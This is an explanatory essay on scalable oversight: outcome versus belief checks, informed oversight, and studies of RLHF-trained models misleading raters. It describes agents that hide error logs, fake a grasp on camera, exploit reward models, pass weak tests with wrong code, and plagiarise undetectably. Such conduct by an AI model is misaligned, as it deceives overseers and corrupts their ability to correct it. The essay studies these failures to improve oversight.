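# Checking an AI agent's results or its beliefs about its overseer's interests

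## Judging the result or judging what the agent believes about it

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions to carry out a task. It may write and run code, send messages, place orders or control a machine. The overseer is whoever judges the agent's work, whether one person, a group, or people assisted by other AI systems. Her judgement usually reaches the agent as a reward, a number that training adjusts the agent to increase. She can judge the results by whether they seem good to her. She can also judge them by whether the agent, given everything it knows, believes they serve her interests.

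An overseer who understands the work better than the agent does has little use for the agent's opinion, but that changes once the agent is the more capable of the two. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the observation that human feedback grows less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. The resulting problem of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors is called scalable oversight. Feedback is reliable here if it tracks the overseer's interests, meaning what she would judge good if she were fully informed. What she approves of today may be different, as when a treasurer approves accounts that conceal a theft.

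### How people's judgements train an agent

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a simple version, a rater picks the better of two attempts at a task. The developer fits a reward model, a program that predicts the rater's choices, and then trains the agent to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on the method at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that he liked its simplicity because it makes clear the assumption that the rater can tell which of two attempts is better.

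Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out the usual mathematical model of the rater. If $G(s)$ is the true value of attempt $s$, she prefers $s$ to a rival $s'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the better one. She makes mistakes, but fewer when the difference is large. Given enough comparisons from a rater who sees everything, a developer can recover $G$ up to an added constant, and a constant changes no ranking. A rater who sees only part of what happened compares something else, namely what she *expects* each attempt to be worth, given what she saw. Training then favours attempts that look good to her.

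Lang and Forré give three obstacles to asking the overseer directly for the true value. She may see only part of what the agent did. She may see all of it but lack the competence to judge it, as when the agent offers a proof of a mathematical conjecture and she cannot tell whether the proof is correct. And even if she could recognise every relevant feature of the result, she may not have full access to her own values, and so be unable to say how much each feature matters to her. This last obstacle would remain however much the agent showed or explained to her.

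### Two checks

Let $V$ be how well a result serves the overseer, measured by her interests. For a plan $a$, let $o$ be what she observes of the plan and its result, and let $k$ be everything the agent knows. The outcome check scores the plan by

$$E_{\text{overseer}}[\,V(a)\mid o\,],$$

and the belief check scores it by

$$E_{\text{agent}}[\,V(a)\mid k\,].$$

Each expression is an average over the possible values of $V$, weighted by the overseer's probabilities in the outcome check and by the agent's probabilities in the belief check.

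The formula for the belief check describes an ideal. In practice, the overseer has only a *reading* of the agent's expectation, which she might take from the agent's written reasoning, its answers to questions, or measurements of its internal state. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that an agent's beliefs may be hidden from its developers, in which case no training objective can depend on them directly. Any practical belief check can therefore fail because the agent's belief is wrong or because the overseer misreads it.

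In the outcome check, $o$ depends on when the overseer looks. In the conversation with Filan, Christiano imagined an agent that writes an email to a friend for him. He could judge the text before it goes out, wait for the friend's reply, or look back after three years and ask what the agent's decisions had done for the friendship. Waiting makes judging easier, since he can see whether the friend understood, but it also creates more opportunity for something to manipulate the measures he relies on. He thought some early judgements would be very hard for a person, such as which of two drafts of an infrastructure bill is better.

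### Three plans

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks an agent to look after its reserve. The agent can carry out one of three plans. Plan P puts the money into a fund whose statements show strong growth, although part of the money is gone. Plan Q uses an ordinary deposit account. Plan R borrows against the charity's building and buys shares. The numbers below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

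| Plan | What the treasurer expects | What the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| R | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The outcome check picks P. A belief check with a perfect reading picks R. Q is the best plan and comes second both times.

Both checks go wrong because the plan with the highest score may be overrated rather than good. The treasurer overrates P by 5 points and the agent overrates R by 6. The problem is worse when the agent can search through thousands of plans, because it is more likely that at least one of them is badly overrated. Training the agent on the treasurer's feedback would teach it her error. With $\beta=1$ in the rater model above, she prefers P to Q about 88 percent of the time, but she would do so only about 5 percent of the time if she could see the missing money.

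Now suppose that the instrument the treasurer uses to learn the agent's expectation has come to repeat her own opinion. It reports 9 for P, 7 for Q and 3 for R, so the belief check picks P again. Her position is arguably worse than before, because she now has what looks like independent confirmation. Christiano described the same problem to Filan using the example of a system trained to say whether there is a cat in a scene. The system may instead learn to say whether a person would think there is a cat. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent whose answers match what its evaluator believes.

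Their paper also supplies exact terms for the difference between P and R. An answer to a question about some quantity $Y$ is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of $Y$. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, that is, if for every alternative $\hat{y}$

$$\Pr_{\text{agent}}(Y=y\mid \text{what it observes}) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{agent}}(Y=\hat{y}\mid \text{what it observes}).$$

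(The belief check above uses an average, while this definition uses the most probable value, but the difference doesn't matter in this example.) An honest agent would say that P is worth 4, which is correct, and that R is worth 8, which it believes but is wrong. Even a perfect reading of the agent's beliefs therefore gives the treasurer honest answers, which are true only where the agent's beliefs are true.

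Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, once an agent in a position to guess an answer correctly passes some capability threshold, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This is the main reason to expect belief checks to gain on outcome checks over time. A better agent makes fewer mistakes like R, but the treasurer's mistake about P remains. However, the theorem assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and it covers only questions about the values of those variables. It is doubtful whether "how well this serves the treasurer" is such a variable.

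### Facts and interests

An agent can be wrong about R in two ways: it can misjudge what happened, or it can misjudge how much the overseer likes or dislikes it. Lang and Forré model a person's valuation as a sum over features of what happened, where the extent to which each feature is present is multiplied by how much she likes or dislikes it. They use the model to describe human evaluators' errors, but it also applies to an agent's.

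Suppose R has two features that matter to the treasurer, the money it earns and the mortgage on the building. She gives each unit of earnings a weight of 1 and a mortgage a weight of −6. If the plan earns 8 and mortgages the building, its value is $8 \times 1 + 1 \times (-6) = 2$. An agent that foresees both features correctly but thinks she is indifferent to mortgages uses a weight of 0 and arrives at 8. Its only error is about her interests. If she really is indifferent to mortgages, an agent that understands her interests perfectly could still misjudge the market and expect the shares to earn 8 when they earn 2.

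An overseer can rely on an agent's beliefs about facts, such as "the money is gone", without relying on its beliefs about her interests, such as "she would object". In one scheme that Christiano outlined to Filan, the system reports what it believes each action would lead to, and people judge how good the resulting world would be. This works in the mortgage version of R. The agent reports earnings of 8 and a mortgage, the treasurer applies her own weight of −6 to the mortgage, and R drops to 2. P drops to 4 when the agent reports the missing money, and Q wins. In the version where the agent has misjudged the market, the treasurer ends up with R because the scheme uses the agent's forecast of 8 rather than her own estimate of 3, which was much closer to the true value of 2.

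The scheme also needs reports in terms the treasurer can use. Christiano illustrated the difficulty with a system that represents the world as atoms bouncing around. It could search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but it would have no direct way to search for one that leaves the people there happy. The treasurer also has to know her own weights, and no amount of information from the agent removes that obstacle.

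### Beliefs, motives and intent alignment

A belief about what is good for the overseer is different from a wish to bring it about. Christiano described to Filan an AI system that sets up a nice village in front of a camera while things go terribly everywhere else. To keep the camera from turning away from the village, the system must in some sense represent what the camera would show if it turned, yet it has no aim of making things better there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds a research problem on cases like this, in which a model has decisive information that the people judging it lack.

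This indifference harms the belief check less than it might seem to. The agent's expectation that P is worth 4 is accurate whatever the agent wants, and a treasurer who could read it would turn P down. The agent's motives matter because they can affect what she is able to read. If its reward depends on her choosing P, it has an incentive to keep that estimate out of anything she might see.

The motive an overseer would like to find is usually called intent alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defined an AI system A as aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He meant this to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. A system that buys apples for someone because it thinks she likes them, when she actually prefers oranges, is aligned on this definition because it is trying to get her what she wants. Better information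 would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Beliefs matter to this definition because whether an agent is *trying* to do something depends on what it expects its actions to do. Suppose one agent carries out P and another carries out R, both with the expectations in the table. The first expected 4 from P and 7 from Q, so it was not trying to serve the treasurer. The second expected 8 from R and took the plan it thought best for her. Judging their intent by results alone would wrongly favor the first agent, since P turns out to be worth 4 and R only 2. An overseer deciding which agent to trust with a new task therefore has good reason to ask about their beliefs, though one who only wants the reserve to be safe this year may reasonably care more about the results.

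Christiano conceded that a broader definition that also required the system to be right about what H wants would be defensible. He preferred the narrow definition because the broad one includes problems he considered less urgent and likely to need different techniques. He also called the narrow definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, and equating a system's aim with the objective that shaped it seemed to him a mistake, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness but humans do not generally aim at it. He found the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic.

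Filan also worried that talk of intent assumes a mind divides into beliefs and desires, when a trained neural network is a mass of numbers with no obvious division of that kind. Christiano agreed that the language was shorthand. He expected a system with many parts that one could interpret as beliefs and many that one could interpret as pursuing something, but no coherent set of either. If he is right, $E_{\text{agent}}[V\mid k]$ may not correspond to a single quantity inside a real network, and different readings of the same agent could disagree without any of them being faulty.

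### Scoring the steps of the reasoning

Process supervision is easy to confuse with the belief check, because it also looks past the final answer. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts an outcome reward, which is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, with a process reward that adds up a score for every step:

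$$R_{\text{proc}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

An outcome reward is easy to produce wherever a verifier exists, but it cannot show which step went wrong. Step scores can, but they take more work to produce, and an agent can exploit them more easily if the developer specifies them badly. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) traces step scoring to work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023, and reports that labels on single steps often reveal errors that don't show in the final answer.

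These scores measure whether a step is valid, not what the agent expects the result to be worth to anyone. For example, the charity's agent might defend P in three lines: the fund's statements show growth of 9 percent, the deposit account pays 4 percent, and so the fund shows the higher growth. Every line is correct and the argument earns full marks, although none of the lines mentions the missing money.

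Process supervision depends on the overseer's competence much as the outcome check does. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) observes that in this setting the model's output is fully readable, but labels for whether each step is correct are scarce and may have to come from a human expert or a formal verifier. The overseer can still use the same text for a belief check by reading it for what the agent believes about her interests. A line such as "she would object if she saw this" may be a valid step, and it is strong evidence that the agent believes she would object.

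### What the cases have to settle

The treasurer's table leaves open how often real situations resemble P or R. When raters see only part of a result, does training merely add noise to an agent's behaviour, or does it push the agent towards results that look better than they are? P would lose its appeal if the overseer knew everything the agent knows about how good an action is, but can she know that much when the agent is more capable than she is? If she can't, she might train a model to answer questions about what it knows, but she would need a way to tell an honest answer from a copy of her own opinion. She might instead look for beliefs in a network's internal state, but this would work only if what she finds is a belief and still tracks the agent's expectations in situations she has never tested.

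Other questions concern the agent. Should an agent that sincerely believes it knows the overseer's interests let her overrule it, and what happens when its belief is wrong? Does it help if the agent aims for her approval before it acts, so that nobody has to wait for results? What should an overseer do with an agent that says, when asked, that she would object to what it is doing, but does it anyway?

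## Raters who see only part of the result

To check outcomes, an overseer only needs to recognise good work, even if she doesn't know how to do it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on the assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." If they are right, a person can train an agent to do things she could never do herself, and can still judge it by its results after it becomes more capable than she is.

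### Where judging is easier than doing

Games fit the assumption well. A game of Go ends with a winner, and anyone who knows the rules can tell who won. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that turned the game in its favour, though Leike and colleagues say no human would have recommended it. An overseer who scored each move by how sensible it looked would have marked this one down, but one who waited for the result would have credited it. The second overseer also wouldn't have had to work out which of many earlier actions led to the result, a problem called credit assignment, because the learning algorithm does that.

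Some mathematical problems are also easier to check than to solve. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this, and Leike and colleagues take that belief as support for their assumption. A program can also check every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. Unit tests give programmers a weaker check, because they compare a piece of code's output with the right answer only for the inputs someone chose to test.

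People can also recognise some things that they would struggle to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, each a choice between two short video clips. The judging took less than an hour of one person's time. The developers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip, but a robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. The paper behind the post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), reports that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

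The assumption that results are easier to check than to produce fails for yes-or-no questions, because an overseer who wants to check a "yes" has to work out the answer herself. Leike and colleagues thought the assumption holds again if she also asks for an explanation, since assessing an explanation is usually easier than producing one. Their claim matters a good deal for agents that give advice, and later evidence bears directly on it.

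### A hand in front of a ball

The backflip post also describes a failure, in which OpenAI wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and people judged its attempts from video. The hand moved between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. Nothing suggests that the agent had any notion of a camera or a rater. Training reinforced a position that people liked. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

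The repair was easy because the developers had noticed what the raters were missing. OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

An agent can also score well without fooling any person, by exploiting the reward model, the program that stands in for the rater. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. A developer can catch this by watching the agent play, but it is harder to catch if the outputs that exploit the reward model also fool people.

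### More convincing answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether that happens under ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that puzzle, an average of 34.

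For each task, the researchers drew 250 questions and had people rate the model's output from before and after training. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements, saw each question only once, and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

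Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one with a reward model they had fitted to judgements on the same kind of task and the other with a reward model fitted to the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Passing these tests correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

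| Training run | Rise in approval | Rating errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. In the first row, raters who had the passage and the model's argument in front of them were wrong more than half the time after the training, which is worse than choosing between the two answers by coin toss. Asking for an explanation helps an overseer only if wrong answers are harder to defend than right ones, and this training made wrong answers easier to defend.

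The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence, and they argued more consistently for wrong answers than the earlier versions had. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its raters wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same puzzle passed 58.3 percent and was easier to recognize as wrong. Raters put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

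The time limit may explain the raters' errors, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit or the skill of the raters. They point out, however, that much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained people who may spend only a minute on each judgement. Both models were also small, at seven billion parameters each, so the error rates apply only to those models and those raters in 2024. A more capable model would get more answers right but might also defend its wrong ones better, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

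These results don't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on these models it did about as well as guessing. The probe may have missed a belief that was there, but if the models had no such belief, checking their beliefs would not have caught the wrong answers either.

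### Help for the rater

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The problem was therefore the raters' limits rather than judging by results in itself, which suggests giving the raters help.

Leike and colleagues had proposed a method for this called recursive reward modelling. The overseer trains an agent on a task she can judge alone. That agent then helps her judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and most educated people could judge whether a helper had done it well.

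The scheme needs the helpers to cover everything that matters together, because the agent may push any aspect they neglect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues also left open whether a helper's small mistakes grow into larger ones further up the chain. Researchers have since tried helpers that write test cases, criticise answers or debate each other. Wen and colleagues note that most of this work did not measure performance on subtle, misleading errors, which are the kind the raters in their own study needed help with.

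### Hidden error messages

Lang and colleagues show why collecting more ratings doesn't average out mistakes that come from a partial view, as it would random mistakes. In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can add an instruction to the CUDA installation command that discards any error message.

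Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 to the rater, and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4 if the log shows the error, and to −5 if the agent hid it, because she dislikes concealment. Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log shows the drivers and then goes quiet, she cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If she thinks these equally likely, she values the quiet log at

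$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-5)=-2.$$

A visible failure scores −4, so concealing it earns the agent two points. The table shows the average score for each of the agent's options, across success and failure, with this rater and with one who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 0.9.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, suspicion 0.5 | Apparent value, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
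| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training on the first rater's feedback produces an agent that hides errors. With these values, hiding stops paying once her suspicion exceeds 5/6.

Making raters more suspicious can also train the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA now works only one time in ten. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which has a value of 1. But this leaves a quiet log, which a suspicious rater scores at −4.4 because she thinks the agent probably hid a failure. An attempt with open logging is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training therefore favours an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure at least shows that the agent concealed nothing.

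An agent may also accept a worse result to make a success visible. In a second example, it installs Python and can then try to install a package called NumPy. By default the log records only errors. A longer log that confirms success annoys the reader, which subtracts one point. With an even chance of success, the quiet attempt is worth 2 more than Python alone and the verbose one 1.5 more. A rater who thinks silence means success only one time in ten gives the quiet attempt −0.25, so training picks the verbose one. A rater who thinks silence means success nine times in ten values a silent log at 4.5, and the agent then gets the highest rating by not installing NumPy at all.

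Lang and colleagues prove that these examples follow a general pattern. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a way of behaving $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value in the rater's eyes. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which she overestimates its results and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

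Suppose that training selects $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which looks at least as good to her as the truly best behaviour $\pi^*$ but is worth less. The gap between appearance and truth must be larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, and therefore

$$\big[E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[E^-(\pi^*)-E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]>0.$$

At least one bracket has to be positive. If the first is positive, the rater overestimates the agent by more than she would have overestimated the best behaviour, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the agent has given up real value and the rater underestimates it by less than she would have underestimated the best behaviour, which they call overjustification. Neither definition depends on what the agent believes or intends.

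The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the developer treats her as if she saw everything. Under these assumptions, whenever the rater's partial view makes training go wrong, the error favours behaviour that looks good to her, so a partial view does more than add noise.

Checking a sample of cases in full is an obvious remedy, and Lang and colleagues mention mixing complete evaluations with partial ones that take less effort. The first rater in the CUDA example shows how much checking this might require. If she inspects a fraction $f$ of the quiet logs in full and the agent's reward averages over all cases, the average reward for hiding errors is $4.5-1.5f$, which stays above 3.5 until she inspects two thirds of those logs. If she also takes off a further 17 points for each concealed failure she finds, inspecting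 a tenth is enough.

An audit has to reveal more than the original rating did. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled just as their raters were. Running all 34 tests on a sample of programs would have exposed the bad ones, but reading them for another ten minutes might not have.

### Crediting the belief behind the feedback

Another remedy is to reinterpret the rater's feedback without changing what she sees. Lang and Forré propose modeling what she believed had happened. If she approves when the robot hand is only in front of the ball, the developer infers that she thought it was holding the ball, and rewards grasping from then on. Her approval was good evidence about her values even though she was wrong about the hand.

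Formally, let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is present in what actually happened, $\xi$, and let $\epsilon_i(o)$ be how strongly the rater believes it is present after seeing $o$. If she gives feature $i$ a weight $w_i$, then

$$\text{true value}=\sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\,w_i,\qquad \text{feedback}=\sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,w_i.$$

A developer who knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ can look for weights that reproduce the feedback and use them to calculate true values.

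More than one set of weights may fit a rater's feedback. In the charity's case, the treasurer gave earnings a weight of 1 and a mortgage on the building a weight of −6. If nothing she sees makes her believe there is a mortgage, her feedback depends on earnings alone, and mortgage weights of −6, 0 and 100 fit it equally well. If one report makes her believe that there is a mortgage and that earnings are 8, she gives it a score of 2, which shows that the mortgage's weight is −6. The report could even be false, as long as the developer knows that she believed it. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the features of everything that can happen are linear combinations of the features she believes in across her observations.

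The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. Each actually adds 10 to the value of having the drivers. But if she thinks the two are equally likely, her choices would be the same if success added 20 with error messages off and 0 with them on. An agent that learned those values would hide errors, even though the developer had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

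Lang and colleagues tried such training in four simulated settings where the standard method had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, the CUDA case with even odds, the agent kept hiding errors. The theory predicted ambiguity in that case and in one of the three successes, which they therefore attribute to luck.

Specifying the beliefs is the larger practical difficulty, since nobody has a list of the features a person uses when she judges something. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs produce only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and Forré also show that a substitute model can be used if its features translate linearly into the rater's in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building one from a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), but call the proposal preliminary. The developer must also know $\lambda$,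 which includes knowing whether the hand really held the ball, and on tasks beyond human ability the agent may be the only one who knows such facts.

### Late, irreversible and lucky results

Sometimes the overseer has to judge a result before it exists. Leike and colleagues give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. The overseer can wait, and later evidence will often be better. But training needs many judgements, and an ecosystem can't be sped up like the simulation in which the backflipping robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience while one person gave less than an hour of feedback. During a long wait, other causes also affect the result, so it becomes harder to tell what the agent's action contributed.

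Waiting for the result does not help when the overseer cannot allow that result even once. Leike and colleagues mention emails that an assistant should never send and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. A developer can restart a simulation after a disaster, but in the real world the agent has to learn to avoid such states without visiting them. One approach they list is feedback on situations the agent has not yet been in. The overseer then judges a forecast, so her verdict can only be as good as the forecast.

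Luck can mislead an overseer even when results are prompt and fully visible. With even odds of success, trying CUDA with open logging is the right decision, worth 3.5 on average against 1 for stopping. Half the time it ends at −4, and an overseer who judged the decision by that result alone would call it a mistake. Training handles this fairly well because the agent repeats the task and the algorithm responds to the average. An overseer would need about 36 installations to expect an average two standard errors above 1.

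Rare disasters take longer to show up. A plan with a 1 percent chance of ruin each time it is used will produce 50 good results in a row about 60 percent of the time.

When raters see only part of the result, training can teach an agent to hide bad luck and reveal good luck. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, chance decides whether the agent starts in a bad position, and the rater cannot see which start it had. A useful detour would reveal a bad start, so training can favour skipping it, even though the agent then does worse. If the start was good and the detour is harmful, training can favour taking the detour to show the rater the good start.

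Luck can change the result of a decision, but not what the agent expected when it chose. For a one-time decision, such as whether to mortgage the charity's building, an overseer can therefore learn more from what the agent knew beforehand than from the result.

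## An overseer who knows everything the agent knows

If what the agent knew beforehand is the best guide to a one-time decision, it would help the overseer to know the same things. A treasurer who knew everything the agent knew about Plan P would know that part of the money is gone, and she would score the plan 4 instead of 9. She would not also need to read the agent's beliefs, because her rating would already reflect whatever justified them. The rating would not reflect the agent's mistakes about her interests, so she would still mark Plan R down for the mortgage. In 2016 Christiano named the task of getting an overseer into this position the informed oversight problem. He later described informed oversight as being able to figure out everything an agent knows about how good a proposed action is.

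### Copied work

Christiano's first example was an agent that has to produce original art. Its overseer is smarter than it is, but she cannot tell an original work from a copy of something she has never seen. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* moves the example to a library, where the agent has to write an original analysis and the overseer has time to check only a small fraction of the books. If the library holds a million books and she needs a minute to compare each with the analysis, a full check takes almost two years. To plagiarize, the agent only has to open one book, and if it told her which one, she could confirm the plagiarism in a minute. Her greater intelligence doesn't help much, because she lacks one fact that the agent learned while doing the work.

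Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a mathematical version. The agent's job is to output a random string of bits. It can cheat with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to run backwards, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits. The agent picks a short string $x$, puts 111 in front of it and outputs SHA-256 of the result. If $x$ has 100 bits, an overseer who doesn't know it has $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, possible inputs to try. Trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years. If she knew $x$, she could prove the cheating by computing SHA-256 once.

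Arbital also describes an agent that fills in part of a Sudoku grid. The overseer may not be able to tell whether its entries belong to a full solution, but the agent can show her the solution and has good reason to. In the string example, only cheating has a short proof, and an agent that cheated has no reason to supply it. A commenter on the entry asks how an overseer could obtain such negative arguments.

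If the overseer watched the agent work and understood what she saw, she would learn which book it opened. But an agent also learns things in training that don't appear in any single step of its work. An agent that defends a computer network may have learned from millions of records which patterns precede an attack, and an overseer with the same records may not have. She could refuse to reward anything she doesn't understand. Christiano objected that every action has some consequences she understands and some she doesn't. An agent rewarded only for benefits she can foresee also has no reason to use the rest of its knowledge on her behalf.

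### A weaker standard

In December 2022 Christiano defended a less demanding standard in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. The overseer evaluates a random sample of the agent's decisions with help from other AI systems. Her evaluations must be good enough that an action predictably gets a low reward if the agent knows she would reject it after reflecting with enough time and information. The reward then ranks actions by how good they are, as far as the agent can tell, so training should select an agent that tries to take good actions.

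Under this standard, Plan P has to score low because the agent knows about the missing money. Plan R can still score high because the agent expects the treasurer to like it. The standard protects her against harm that the agent foresees, but not against its honest mistakes.

Alfour doubted that the helpers could keep up. He imagined a supervisor that judges plans well when their effects appear within a day. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the supervisor and the humans approve. Christiano asked how the planner had learned this and why the supervisor had not learned it the same way. In the arrangement they discussed, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of one network and learn from the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans that humans rate highly with the supervisor's help, and the supervisor for accurate answers about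 what plans would do. If the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor also gets the result.

Alfour's example was a planner that searches the internet for teaching techniques and tries ten of them until one works. Christiano pointed out that a supervisor with access to those trials could learn from them too. This seems a good answer to the claim that the supervisor *cannot* know what the planner knows. But the supervisor might still not use that knowledge in its answers. Christiano said his own work concentrated on cases where it doesn't, which is the problem of training a reporter.

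Alfour's second worry was that a planner that keeps notes and uses outside tools becomes part of a larger system, and its own beliefs may explain less and less of what that system does. Christiano granted that even a network with pencil and paper could, in principle, end up deliberately disempowering everyone without representing that fact internally. Knowing everything the network knew would not help an overseer in that case, so she would have to treat the notes and tools as part of the agent. Christiano doubted that this made the problem fundamentally harder. He argued that if an AI system is hard to align only because it will build or join a larger system that is hard to align, something must still explain why the larger system is hard to align.

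### A fine for cheating that she rarely catches

A reward can be predictably low even if the overseer seldom catches the agent, provided that she fines it heavily when she does. Saunders applies a rule that Jeremy Bentham proposed for criminal punishment in 1789, which is to raise the penalty as the chance of detection falls. If cheating gains $g$ when she misses it, she catches it with probability $p$, and the fine is $F$, then cheating loses on average when

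$$(1-p)\,g-pF<0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad F>\frac{1-p}{p}\,g .$$

With a gain of 1 and a 1 percent chance of detection, the fine must exceed 99. In the library, the overseer can achieve that chance by comparing the analysis with 10,000 of the million books, chosen at random. If she can check only one book, the fine must exceed 999,999. For the random string, where she might guess a single $x$, the fine must exceed $10^{30}$.

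The rule works only if the agent foresees the fine. If an agent learns from experience and has a one-in-a-million chance of being caught each time it cheats, it can cheat 100,000 times with about a 90 percent chance of never being fined. Meanwhile, training rewards it for cheating. Saunders therefore assumes that the agent correctly models how the overseer sets its reward. He also assumes that the overseer can specify a set of evidence that always includes something that would expose the cheating. If no such evidence exists, $p$ is zero and no fine is large enough to deter cheating.

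False alarms are also a problem. If an agent earns 1 for honest work but is wrongly fined 99 in 1 percent of cases, the fines cancel nearly all of its reward on average. Saunders considered letting the random evidence be any string of text up to some length. These strings would include advice about every possible deception, but he noted that they would also include some that would persuade the overseer that safe actions are forbidden.

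An agent that isn't sure whether it has copied something may become too cautious. Suppose that an analysis of Shakespeare is worth 1, an analysis of an obscure blog post is worth 0.3, and each has a 20 percent chance of accidentally resembling existing work. If this happens, the Shakespeare analysis resembles ten books and the blog analysis resembles one. If the overseer checks 1 percent of the library and imposes a penalty of 100 when it finds a match, the expected penalties are about 1.9 and 0.2, so the agent writes about the blog post. Saunders proposed dividing a base penalty of 1 by the actual chance of detection in each case. Both expected penalties are then 0.2, so the agent writes about Shakespeare. He considered it unrealistic to assume that the overseer knows this chance, and suggested using a lower bound instead.

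A fixed fine also gives an uncertain agent a reason to choose work in which any copying would be hard to find. If it copies from one book rather than ten, its expected fine falls by about 90%, although its conduct is no better.

### Defining what a program knows

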